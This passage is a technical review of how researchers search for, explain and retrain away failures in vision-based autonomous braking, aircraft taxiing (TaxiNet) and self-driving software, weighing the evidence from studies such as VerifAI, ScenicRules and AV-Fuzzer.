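Dreossi and colleagues tested 1,000 such images on AlexNet and Inception-v3, two networks trained on general photographs. AlexNet tended to miss cars between the two lanes. The table shows the results of returning some of these scenes to the full simulation, all at the same low brightness.

| Initial speed (mph) | Initial distance (m) | Obstacle's position | ρ |
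|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | middle | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | middle | −23.86 |
| 27 | 45 | right | 9.09 |
| 31 | 56 | middle | −24.38 |
| 31 | 56 | left | 12.41 |

When the obstacle was moved sideways, AlexNet recognised it, and the collision became a safe stop. The classifier's output is yes or no, so ρ can jump by more than 30 metres when that output changes. A search that follows ρ would have little indication that such a jump was near, as with the transmission's gear requirements, so spreading the samples evenly is sensible. Three other candidates, including a car 50 metres away at 28 mph, ended without a collision, and the team labels these misclassifications benign.

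The collisions are a little odd, because a car travelling at 25 mph needs to decelerate at only about 2 m/s² to stop within the radar's 30-metre range, perhaps a quarter of what an ordinary car can manage on a dry road. The simulated car presumably speeds up, brakes late or brakes weakly. The example therefore demonstrates the method better than it shows which errors are dangerous on a real road.

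In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi and colleagues contrast two cars that Inception-v3 missed. One is too far away to be a hazard. The other is slightly on the wrong side of the road, and close enough to "potentially" cause a violation. The image of the closer car is probably the one that the 2017 paper reports as an isolated error for this network, with the car 4.88 metres away. If so, the full simulation had already shown that this error does not cause a collision. The radar covers that distance, and the braking car crashes at 4 mph and above whatever the classifier outputs. In this system, the errors that caused collisions involved cars 40 to 56 metres away.

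### Retraining a cow detector

The group's second braking system has no radar. It runs in a driving simulator from the online school Udacity, and the car brakes when a small network classifies a camera image as "cow" rather than "not cow". The network was trained on 800 road images and classified 95% of another 200 correctly. The team then varied the cow's sideways position, its rotation and the amount of red in the image. The car hit the cow for most of the misclassified images they tried in the simulator.

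In their 2018 paper, Dreossi and colleagues added misclassified images to the training set and retrained the network, once with the usual cross-entropy loss and once with a hinge loss. Both versions reached about 92% accuracy on validation images, but with either one the car still hit a cow in an adversarial position. The car was moving more slowly at impact than before because the network recognised the cow earlier, but the paper doesn't report the speeds, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

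This result is compatible with high validation accuracy, because accuracy is an average over images and a falsifier needs only one bad configuration. An error rate of 8% leaves many. The experiment is also an imperfect test of training on system failures, because the paper defines the added images as those the first network got wrong, whether or not they led to a collision. In a 2020 version of the paper, Dreossi and colleagues report that adding counterexamples raised another object detector's accuracy by around 10%, but this too measures the detector's performance rather than the car's.

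A separate experiment varied the hinge loss, which for one image is

max(0, k + confidence in the wrong label − confidence in the right label).

With k = −0.1, training penalizes the network only when the wrong label outscores the correct one by more than 0.1. This was meant to focus training on confident mistakes.

| k | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
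| −0.01 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| −0.05 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| −0.25 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

Dreossi and colleagues conclude that a negative k improves accuracy on counterexamples but reduces it on ordinary images, though they call the result very preliminary. At k = −0.01, the opposite happened. The results for larger negative values fit their description, but guessing could also explain them, since it achieves 50% accuracy with two labels. The paper also reports the log loss, which penalises misplaced confidence, and it lies between 0.68 and 0.70 in every case. A network that gave both labels a confidence of 50% on every image would score 0.69. Such a network would also have a hinge loss of zero for every k in the table, so training would do little to improve it.

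The network may therefore have scored 89% only because it labelled almost every image "cow" and most of the counterexamples were cows the first network had missed. Separate accuracy figures for images with and without cows would show whether this happened. Without them, the table is weak evidence that penalising confident mistakes makes a network more robust.

### Realistic changes and deliberate attacks

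The 2018 paper's case for *semantic* adversarial analysis doesn't depend on these experiments. The paper proposes that a search should target failures of the whole vehicle and change meaningful features of the scene, such as an object's position or colour, because such changes can arise naturally. Dreossi and colleagues add in 2020 that robustness to pixel changes is unnecessary when those changes don't make the system fail. Engineers could then use their limited computing power on the errors that do.

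One objection from security is that an attacker doesn't have to choose natural changes. The group concedes part of this, writing that arbitrary modifications are "indeed worth considering with a security mind set". *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial input as one that belongs to an allowed set, satisfies a distance limit and produces some target behaviour. An ordinary pixel attack allows any image close to the original and aims for a wrong label, while the semantic version allows rendered scenes and aims to make the whole system violate its specification. An attacker can enlarge the allowed set and still aim for a collision, so the objection counts against the limits on changes but not against system-level specifications.

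Recent security work considers attacks that fall between arbitrary pixel changes and natural scenes. *AdROD* (2026), a defence for object detectors in cars, assumes that attackers attach patterns to vehicles or project them onto stop signs, and that they may know everything about the detector except the random numbers it draws while running. A search over position and brightness would never produce such patterns, but *AdROD* does assume that attackers can't change every pixel freely. It counts a missed or badly located object as a successful attack, whatever the car does next.

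An attack that fools a detector does not necessarily make the car dangerous. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues, who found that attacks causing over 70% misdetection could still have no effect on a full driving system with tracking, planning and control. It also cites Sato and colleagues, who used patches on the road surface to make a lane-centring system steer a car out of its lane before a driver could react. Wang's result does not show that an attack designed to cause a collision would also be harmless.

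Some attacks use data shared between cars rather than the victim's camera. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), a car sends its neighbours false sensor data that shifts the apparent position of another vehicle by up to half a metre. In closed-loop simulation, making a vehicle in the next lane appear to be in the victim's lane caused the victim to brake unnecessarily on 9 of 12 clear roads. Making a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the victim's lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases. A search over pixels or road scenes would not have found these system-level failures.

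### System-level tests since 2025

Later work has moved from finding single collisions to measuring how much perception error a car can tolerate. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) drove a simulated car towards a stationary one 500 times at constant speed. They used 181,000 images to estimate how often the object detector YOLO11 recognises the obstacle at each distance. They widened these estimates to allow for sampling error and for variation within each distance band, then combined them with a model of the brakes to bound the probability of a safe stop.

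The bounds were checked against 500 runs of the braking system itself, each starting from 50 metres at 20 metres per second, and 330 of the runs ended in a crash. The bounds contained the 95% interval for the true crash rate at every band width tested, while those from an earlier method that ignored sampling error never did. However, the proof behind the bounds assumes that a fitted curve captures how much the detection rate can change within a band.

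*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) also saves effort by not testing everything. Its example is a braking system that takes the median of three distance sensors, two of which come with a manufacturer's guarantee for certain conditions. In the 35% of cases where both guarantees apply, a proof replaces testing, and all the simulations go to the other 65%. After eight hours, this gave a lower bound of 94.59% on the probability that the car keeps its distance, compared with 91.55% from testing the whole system. The gain depends on the guarantees being true. The "camera" in this example is also just the true distance with random noise, so the result doesn't yet cover the errors of a real network.

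*Perception contracts* cover the cases between the always-right and always-wrong classifiers. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a contract as a bound on perception error that the real network satisfies in at least part of its environment and that is tight enough to keep the whole system safe.

The harm an error does also depends on when and where it happens. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), losing sight of the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of highway runs. The controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared, and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. Testing with a classifier that is always wrong would not reveal this fault, because the vehicle would never reappear. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*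 (2025) finds that the same rate of perception failures does more harm on the open road than at intersections when driving is fast, and more harm at intersections when it is slow.

Standard detection scores don't reflect any of this because they weight all errors equally. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes weighting each error by the effort the car would need to avoid a collision. This works on recorded data, but recordings can't show how the car would have corrected itself.

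*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) applies a similar idea while the car is driving, testing the planner with hypothetical objects to decide where the detector should look. In 465 closed-loop runs, this method had fewer episodes of unnecessary hard braking than any other perception method in the comparison. It had two preventable collisions, compared with six when the detector processed the whole image at full resolution, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

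Perception can be replaced with a perfect or an always-wrong version only if it passes a readable result, such as "car ahead", to the rest of the system. End-to-end driving networks may not do this, because their parts exchange internal numbers that have no agreed correct value. *AD²* (2026) therefore attacks what such networks perceive and measures the effect on overall driving.

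## An aircraft taxiing system: finding failures, explaining them and retraining

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers a taxiing aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A neural network takes each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates how far the plane is to the left or right of the centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway. A handwritten controller converts these estimates into a steering angle.

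Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched for TaxiNet's failures, worked out their causes and retrained the network. Boeing did not tell the researchers at Berkeley which images it had used for training, so they couldn't aim the search at known gaps. After drawing their first conclusions, they learned the training settings, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. The figures below come from this second round.

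Boeing requires the plane to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many of the tests started it up to 8 metres away, so the team used a weaker requirement for them:

◇[0,10] □ (d ≤ 1.5),

where d is the distance from the centreline and the diamond means "eventually". The plane must come within 1.5 metres in the first 10 seconds and then stay there until the run ends at 30 seconds. The robustness value ρ is the best margin over all arrival times up to 10 seconds. A later arrival time leaves fewer moments to check, so 10 seconds always gives the best margin, and ρ is simply 1.5 minus the largest d in the last 20 seconds. If ρ is −30, the plane strayed 31.5 metres from the centreline.

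### Describing scenes with a program

The team ran its tests with VerifAI, a toolkit that Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues introduced in *VERIFAI* (2019). The toolkit runs a loop much like S-TaLiRo's and stores each result in a table. It can choose tests without feedback, by sampling uniformly or using the evenly spread Halton sequence. It can also use earlier results to choose the next test, through the cross-entropy method or Bayesian optimisation. In one early test with feedback, VerifAI found that a car's neural network missed traffic cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, and the car crashed.

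The scenes come from programs in Scenic, a language in which a value can be a range or a probability distribution instead of a fixed number. One program recreates a 2017 accident in Tempe, Arizona, where stopped traffic hid a self-driving car from a driver turning left. It places the two cars on the centrelines of their lanes, shifts a blocking car sideways by up to half a metre, and puts another car 5 to 8 metres behind it. Each run draws a value from every range and produces one scene. A program can also include constraints, and Scenic discards any scene that breaks them and draws again. A Scenic program therefore defines both the allowed set Θ and the probability p(θ) of each scene.

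Until the TaxiNet study, a program's distribution was fixed, so a search couldn't shift it towards failures. Fremont and colleagues added parameters whose values come from an outside sampler, which can use feedback. Their TaxiNet program has six scenario parameters:

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Sideways position | up to 8 m left or right of the centreline |
| Distance along the runway | 0 to 2,000 m |
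| Heading | up to 30° away from the runway's direction |
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm |
| Cloud type | six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | none, or 25% to 100% |

The first four are uniform over their ranges. Clouds and rain depend on each other. With probability 2/3 there is no rain and all six cloud types are equally likely. Otherwise the program draws an amount of rain and chooses only among cloud types that can produce it. The team set the starting positions and angles so that the plane could always reach the centreline within 10 seconds.

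### Nearly half of the random runs failed

The team simulated just over 4,000 random runs in X-Plane, a flight simulator that rendered the camera images and calculated the plane's motion. TaxiNet violated the requirement in 44.8% of them and left the runway entirely in 9.1%. At that failure rate, random sampling finds a counterexample after little more than two runs on average, whereas it had found none in 15,000 runs on the transmission's AT1 requirement. Random sampling was therefore enough to find TaxiNet's failures, and explaining them was the harder task.

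Random sampling also estimated the failure rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. However, the estimate applies to the scenes in the Scenic program, where the plane often starts well off the centreline and at an angle, so ordinary taxiing should be easier.

### Finding the causes

With only six parameters, the team could plot ρ against each one instead of using VerifAI's statistical methods. TaxiNet succeeded in almost all late-morning runs but consistently failed in the early morning, which the team attributes to dim light. It performed about equally well along the whole runway, except between roughly 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where it veered off completely. The airport map shows that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 metres, and in the simulated images the crossing obscures both the centreline and the edge markings.

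The effect of clouds was harder to understand. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm the clear sky was worse. Too much light couldn't explain the afternoon result, because TaxiNet did very well at noon. The team compared images from different times and noticed that the plane's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter.

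To test the shadow explanation, the team fixed the plane's starting position and the clear sky, varied only the time of day, and ran the simulations with and without shadows. Without shadows, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. This explanation is the best supported of the three because the team changed one factor and kept the rest the same, while the other two explanations rest on plots, images and the map.

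They also repeated the failed runs using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the network's errors were necessary for all of these failures. The test doesn't show how large an error the controller can tolerate.

### What retraining achieved

The next table shows the results of retraining. The first three new networks were trained on fresh training sets of the same size as the original. The last three came from training the 82% network for 20 more passes through its data, with 20% more images added.

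| Training images | Runs meeting the requirement | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New, drawn at random from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| New, evenly spread (Halton) | 83% | 0.6% |
| New, with more from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |
| 82% network, more images from the general program | 85% | – |
| 82% network, images from a learned failure distribution | 82% | – |
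| 82% network, intersection images only | 73% | – |

Most of the improvement, from 55% to 82%, came from varied new images chosen without regard to where TaxiNet had failed. These images also removed the failures linked to time of day and clouds. Halton sampling raised the success rate by only one point, which could be chance, but far fewer runs left the runway. The test scenes came from the same Scenic program as the training images, so the results are little evidence of how TaxiNet would perform on other runways or with real cameras.

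The team did use information about failures to train the 86% network. They raised the share of images taken between 1,200 and 1,600 metres along the runway from 20% to 50%, and the share from the first 400 metres from 20% to 35%. Because the training set had a fixed size, this left fewer images of the other stretches. After the change, the plane rarely left the runway at the intersection, though it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. Along the rest of the runway, the network did worse than the two trained on general images.

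The last three rows of the table come from an appendix and are a better test of training on found failures, because they include a control. To learn where the 82% network failed, the team ran the cross-entropy method for about 1,200 simulations. The resulting distribution placed about 95% of its probability between 1,200 and 1,600 metres. Adding images from this distribution left the success rate at 82%, while adding the same number of ordinary images raised it to 85%. Adding only intersection images made the network considerably worse than before.

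Too many intersection images can't be the whole explanation. The 73% experiment added 20% more images from between 1,350 and 1,550 metres, a tenth of the runway. That raised the stretch's share of the training set to (0.1 + 0.2)/1.2, or 25%, the same as its share of the 86% network's training set.

The validation images, which developers usually use to decide which version of a network to keep, may explain part of the difference. The 86% network had validation images from the general program, while the 73% network's validation set also contained the extra intersection images. This could have favoured a version that did well at the intersection and badly elsewhere. Another possible cause is that the intersection hides the markings, so an image taken there gives the network little to learn from. The paper gives only one result per method, so chance differences between training runs may also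 have contributed.

Fremont and colleagues conclude that adding images to the existing set worked no better than generating a larger set from scratch. The failures were most useful for showing which conditions the training data lacked. The best version still failed in 14% of runs, which the team calls clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

### Counterexample-guided data augmentation

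An earlier experiment from the same group had more favourable results. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018), Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues generated road scenes, kept those that an object detector got wrong and added them to the detector's training set. Their image generator had 14 parameters, including the background, the brightness and contrast, and the number, models and positions of the cars. Because the generator placed the cars, it could label every image automatically.

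The team first trained the detector, squeezeDet, on 1,500 images. On ordinary test images, it scored about 98% for both precision (the share of its detections that are real cars) and recall (the share of real cars that it detects). An image counted as a counterexample if either score fell below 75%. The team generated 1,500 counterexamples with each of four sampling methods, using half for training and half for testing. The table gives the average scores from five experiments on a mixture of the test counterexamples.

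| Change to the training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Cropping, flipping and blurring existing images | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Counterexamples from uniform random sampling | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Counterexamples from Halton sampling | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Counterexamples from the cross-entropy method | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Random counterexamples kept a minimum distance apart | 0.77 | 0.88 |

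Dreossi and colleagues conclude that counterexamples improve the detector more than standard changes to existing images. But they did not try adding 750 new images chosen regardless of whether the detector got them wrong, so the gain may come from new scenes in general, as most of the gain did with TaxiNet. The comparison with the original detector is also biased, because the test contains only images that this detector got wrong. Even a copy trained on the same data from a different random start would probably score higher, since it would make somewhat different mistakes.

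Of the four sampling methods, the cross-entropy method found the hardest images, on which the original detector's precision was only 0.37. But training on them gave the lowest recall, probably because the images resembled one another. Adding counterexamples did not harm performance on ordinary images, where scores stayed at 98% or above. Adding more counterexamples did not always help, though. In a separate experiment, adding 17% more images raised precision on new counterexamples from 0.70 to 0.82, while adding 50% raised it to 0.80. When the team repeated the search on each retrained detector, finding enough counterexamples took 6 hours, then 14, then 26.

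The team also looked for patterns in an *error table*, which listed the features of the counterexamples. One combination, a white car seen from behind on a forest road with the other cars facing the camera, appeared 13 times among 500 counterexamples, so they concluded that the detector misses such cars. But a table of failures alone can't show whether a combination causes errors or is just common in the generated images. The TaxiNet table also included successful runs, so the team could compare them with the failures.

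For numerical features, the paper uses principal component analysis to find the direction in which the counterexamples vary most. A feature with a large weight in that direction takes many different values among the failures, so its value probably matters little. The paper states this rule, but then treats the large weight of a car's sideways position as evidence that the detector is sensitive to that position.

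Despite these problems, the table helped find more counterexamples. Sampling guided by it produced 329 in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for uniform sampling. Halton sampling found 287 without any feedback. Training on 250 of the guided images improved the detector about as much as training on 750 random counterexamples.

### Later experiments with better controls

*Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) includes the comparison with random images that was missing in 2018, and it tests the retrained networks on real street photographs. The network labels each pixel of an image, and its score is the overlap between the pixels it labels as car and the true car pixels. A second network makes the simulator's images look realistic. The median score was 0.82 before retraining and 0.84 after further training on the original images. Adding random new images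 raised it to 0.85, and adding images from a search for failures raised it to 0.86. When the search also aimed for images that differed from one another, the median was 0.90. Adding diversity to the search therefore improved the score much more than searching for failures alone did.

A follow-up on images of Mars, *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025), also examines the worst cases. Its search needs no correct labels. One version looks for images where the network gives inconsistent answers after the image is flipped. People then label the images it finds, and retraining on them gave a median score of 0.49 or 0.50, compared with 0.49 for random images. At the fifth percentile, the scores were 0.19 to 0.21 with images from the search and 0.11 with random ones. Further training on the original images alone reached 0.17, so the search accounts for only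 a small part of the improvement, which the paper presents as a safety benefit.

Failures can help more when the training set also shows where the system should behave normally. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, retrained driving models on scenes in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. They divided the scenes into four groups by the time left before a collision and allocated new training scenes to each group in proportion to its failure rate. With the same amount of training, one model avoided a predicted collision 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% for equal shares or random sampling. The figure was 72.3% when they measured the failure rates only once instead of after each round.

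Each dangerous scene had a matching control scene with the same street and parked vehicle but no pedestrian. Without these controls, the collision-free rate rose to 94.4%, but only because the model had learned to brake indiscriminately. Its progress in the scenes without a pedestrian fell from 0.67 to 0.22. A search that scores only collisions would have rated this model the best. On a test track with a pedestrian dummy, safe passages rose from one in five to four in five after retraining. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance.

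Testing a retrained system with the same search also gives an incomplete picture. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) retrained a network for avoiding aircraft collisions, using the correct manoeuvres for crashes that its search had found. A second run of the search still found 55 crashes, 73% fewer than before. We can't tell from these counts whether the network became worse in situations that the search rarely visits.

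Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) retrained TaxiNet in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*. They estimated the set of starting states from which the plane would leave the runway, and added images from that set to the original training data. Retraining shrank the set by 20%, but made some safe starting states unsafe. At one airport, a runway merging from the side still led the plane off course, because the added images contained nothing like it.

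The same team also used the failures to train a monitor that recognises dangerous images while the plane is moving. The plane slows down each time the monitor detects one and stops if the warnings continue. This shrank the unsafe set by 42% without changing TaxiNet's network. However, the monitor sometimes slows the plane unnecessarily and can miss unfamiliar markings.

Neither method guarantees that the remaining failures will disappear. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) points out that repairing a network by further training is not guaranteed to make progress or even to end. It proposes calculating which future states the whole system can reach and turning the safety requirement into constraints on the repair. Such calculations are difficult for systems that use cameras, and current work often uses simplified versions of TaxiNet. For example, *Stochastic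 World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a small network called TinyTaxiNet and a plane moving at a constant 5 metres per second.

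## Complete driving software: searching traffic scenes for rule violations

The TaxiNet tests had no other traffic on the runway, so six numbers were enough to describe each one. Whether a self-driving car fails often depends on what other people do and when, so its scenario parameters include the routes, speeds and timing of other vehicles and pedestrians, along with the road layout, traffic lights and weather.

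### From a general scenario to one run

*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of detail for scenarios. A *functional scenario* describes a situation in plain language, such as one car overtaking another. An *abstract scenario* expresses it as formal constraints. A *logical scenario* has parameters with allowed ranges, which together form the set Θ. A *concrete scenario* gives every parameter a value, so it corresponds to a single θ.

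In the paper's example, the overtaking car starts 10 to 20 metres behind the other car in the same lane, moves to the lane on the left, pulls ahead and returns to the original lane 5 to 10 metres in front. ROADLOGIC uses a logic solver to find a sequence of manoeuvres that satisfies these constraints. A motion planner turns the sequence into a path a car can drive, and a monitor keeps only the runs in which the overtaking happened.

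This last check matters because traffic in a closed loop may not unfold as planned. A rule about passing a bicycle applies only if the car passes one, which may never happen in a random scene. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the rule, works out the different ways its precondition can come true, and builds starting positions and routes for each. It matched the coverage of the best of three other methods with a sixth of the simulations.

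A search also needs a way to represent traffic as a list it can change. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses a grid from an earlier tool, *PAFOT* (2024). The grid has eight positions around the car under test, and each other vehicle has a target position and speed at a few evenly spaced times. For example, a vehicle might start at the front left at 32 mph and then move directly ahead of the car. With speeds grouped into seven bands, each step offers 56 choices, so two vehicles with five steps each have 56^10 possible plans, or about 3 × 10^17. Because the positions are relative to the car, the other vehicles stay close enough to affect it, but they also follow it around, which ordinary traffic does not do.

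### ScenicRules: 19 rules in order of priority

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) tests driving agents against 19 rules at once, including not hitting pedestrians, keeping to the speed limit, staying near the centre of the lane and giving passengers a smooth ride. It sorts the rules into ranked groups, with safety-critical rules at the top.

The benchmark has 200 common scenes and 27 near-accidents, all written as Scenic programs. Half of the common scenes have two other vehicles and a pedestrian, and the other half have no pedestrian. The 100 scenes with a pedestrian were chosen from 3,232 possible combinations of manoeuvres and relative positions by repeatedly adding the combination that differed most from those already chosen. Every combination left out differs from a chosen one in at most two of seven features. The near-accidents come from collision reports published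 by California's Department of Motor Vehicles. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned summaries of the reports into programs in about 30 seconds each, and most needed only small corrections by a person.

The team tested two agents in the MetaDrive driving simulator. One is a rule-based planner that follows a given path. The other is a neural network trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Both are much simpler than commercial driving software. For each scene, a search ran 30 simulations of about 20 seconds each, for a total of 6,810 per agent, or about 38 hours. The search used a *multi-armed bandit* method, which divides the simulations between parts of Θ that have already produced violations and parts it has hardly tried.

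| Scenes | Agent | Counterexamples | Average error value | Combinations of broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | rule-based | 76.6% | 0.127 | 168 |
| Common, vehicles only | PPO | 96.9% | 0.134 | 205 |
| Common, with pedestrians | rule-based | 86.4% | 0.124 | 291 |
| Common, with pedestrians | PPO | 97.7% | 0.161 | 350 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | rule-based | 99.3% | 0.470 | 144 |
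| Near-accident, vehicles only | PPO | 96.5% | 0.252 | 100 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | rule-based | 98.0% | 0.265 | 32 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | PPO | 92.7% | 0.105 | 40 |

A run counts as a counterexample if it breaks any rule, including those on comfort and lane centring, so these percentages are not crash rates. The *error value* is the sum of the weights of the broken rules, where a rule with m rules ranked below it has weight 2^m. In the paper's small example, four rules have weights 8, 4, 1 and 1, so a run that breaks the first and the last scores 9. Each rule weighs more than all the rules below it combined, so a collision outweighs any combination of minor faults. The table shows each error value divided by the highest possible one.

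In common scenes without pedestrians, the PPO policy broke a rule far more often than the planner, but their average error values were nearly equal, so most of the policy's additional violations were probably minor. In near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, the planner's error value was almost twice as high as the policy's. The percentage of counterexamples barely reflects that difference because both agents nearly always broke a rule.

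Chang and colleagues do not compare the bandit search with uniform random sampling, so the table gives evidence about the agents but not about how well the search works. When most runs break some rule, random sampling would probably find a counterexample almost immediately. A search could still be better at finding serious violations, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Evolutionary fuzzing of Apollo

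Failures are much rarer in Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, which includes perception, prediction, planning and control. Most searches on Apollo use *fuzzing*, a technique from software testing that runs a program on many altered inputs until something goes wrong. An evolutionary fuzzer breeds new inputs from the most promising earlier ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *AV-FUZZER*, set out the basic procedure:

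1. Encode each scene as a list of manoeuvres for the nearby vehicles. A vehicle can follow its lane, change lanes, or speed up or slow down to a target speed between 0 and 41 metres per second.
2. Run the scene and compute the *safety potential*, which is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to stop. With 30 metres of free road and a stopping distance of 22, the safety potential is 8. Lower values are more dangerous.
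3. Keep the scenes with the lowest values. Swap manoeuvres between pairs of them (crossover) and change some manoeuvres at random (mutation).
4. When a scene comes close to a crash, pause the main search and try small variations on it.
5. When the values stop improving, generate many random scenes and restart from those least like the scenes already tried.

In the same amount of time, AV-Fuzzer found 13 scenes in which Apollo crashed, random fuzzing found one, and adaptive stress testing, a method based on reinforcement learning, found five. AV-Fuzzer's 13 crashes were of five types, and it found all five within 20 hours. The other methods found at most two types in 200 hours.

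AV-Fuzzer performed less well when later teams used it as a baseline for their own tools. In six hours, *SimADFuzz* (2024) found 35 distinct violations, while AV-Fuzzer found three. *DriveFuzz* (2022) points out that AV-Fuzzer moves only two vehicles and detects only collisions between vehicles, so it would miss 26 of the 34 bugs that DriveFuzz found. *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing* (2021) suggests that AV-Fuzzer can get stuck at near-collisions, and that its restarts find new trajectories about as slowly as random fuzzing.

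*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the structure of Apollo's planning code to choose starting scenes. Apollo sorts driving into 14 situations, such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign. SafePlanner combines 30 of the possible transitions between these situations with different movements of one other vehicle. A genetic algorithm then varies that vehicle's position, manoeuvre and speed. In nine hours, SafePlanner found ten distinct bugs, while random testing found four, all in the first three hours. With either the genetic algorithm or the planned starting scenes removed, SafePlanner found seven, although chance could account for a difference this small.

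*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, 2025) introduces Foresee, a tool that looks for failures by modifying safe runs. Foresee predicts which moments were near misses, cuts out a few seconds around each, and changes the model or steering of a nearby vehicle. The random baseline makes the same changes at randomly chosen moments. The next table lists the comparisons with random search.

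| Tool | What the team counted | With the tool | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | crashes of Apollo | 13 | 1 |
| SimADFuzz | distinct violations in 3 hours | 24 | 14 |
| SafePlanner | distinct bugs in 9 hours | 10 | 4 |
| Foresee, on the driving network InterFuser | collisions | 94 | 33 |
| Foresee, on the driving network TransFuser | collisions | 28 | 21 |

Guided search did better each time, but by very different margins. On TransFuser, the effect was very small by the usual statistical measure. Foresee also saves time but misses some failures. An exhaustive search around every second of the InterFuser runs found 233 collisions, but took about 43 days of computing.

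### Language models as authors of traffic scenes

Fuzzers that score only the distance to other vehicles rarely discover a car that parks too close to a crossing. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, work from the text of ten Chinese and American traffic laws. Their tool, SLaFE, combines a language model with an evolutionary search:

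1. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, describes the moment at which a car breaks the law, including who is present and what they are doing.
2. Further prompts turn the description into five fields: the car's intention, the place, the state of other road users, the car's position relative to a reference point such as a stop line, and the map features required.
3. The tool builds starting scenes from these fields and runs them. Its score is the share of the car's reachable road area that lies in the zone where driving or stopping would break the law.
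4. Mutation adds vehicles that block the lawful space, and changes the speed of vehicles that obstruct the way into the forbidden zone.
5. If a scene also scores well for a similar law, the search for that law can use it too.

SLaFE made Apollo break all ten laws. VioHawk, an earlier tool that depends on hand-designed starting scenes, made it break nine. The other five tools each made it break three at most, and two of them, AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz, made it break none. Liu and colleagues report an average of 5.1 minutes per law for SLaFE and 9.0 for VioHawk.

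The averages can mislead because SLaFE searches for violations of all the laws at once. Its time for each law runs only from the previous violation, so it leaves out earlier work on the same law. The total time is a fairer comparison. SLaFE needed about 51 minutes for ten laws, and VioHawk needed 81 minutes for nine.

Sharing scenes between laws seems to account for most of the gain. Without it, SLaFE found violations of nine laws and took 8.6 minutes on average, which is about as good as VioHawk. The language model therefore mainly replaced work that people had done by hand. It needed careful prompting, since a single prompt gave correct fields for only seven laws, while the sequence of smaller questions did so for all ten. The full tool needed only 5.5 simulations per law, so the starting scenes must already have been close to violations. A test with random changes to the same starting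 scenes would show how much the evolutionary search adds, but the paper doesn't include one.

Ghazal and colleagues use language models to run the search. A cheaper model, the "Student", writes ten scenes at a time in the grid format. When the collision rate and the time to collision stop improving, a stronger model, the "Teacher", reads the recent results and gives the Student new instructions. In the CARLA simulator, 90.8% of the scenes ended in a collision, compared with 79.1% for PAFOT's genetic algorithm. PAFOT produced more collisions per simulated hour (179 against 136), but with much more variation between runs. The team did not test whether one strong model alone could do as well.

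### Collisions the car could not avoid

A search that rewards collisions can succeed by having another driver ram the car under test. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, describes a study that counted every collision, including some for which the pedestrian was responsible. ScenicRules also contains a doubtful example, in which the car under test drives straight across a junction and collides with an oncoming car that is turning left. Chang and colleagues write that the car under test failed to yield, but normally the turning driver has to give way.

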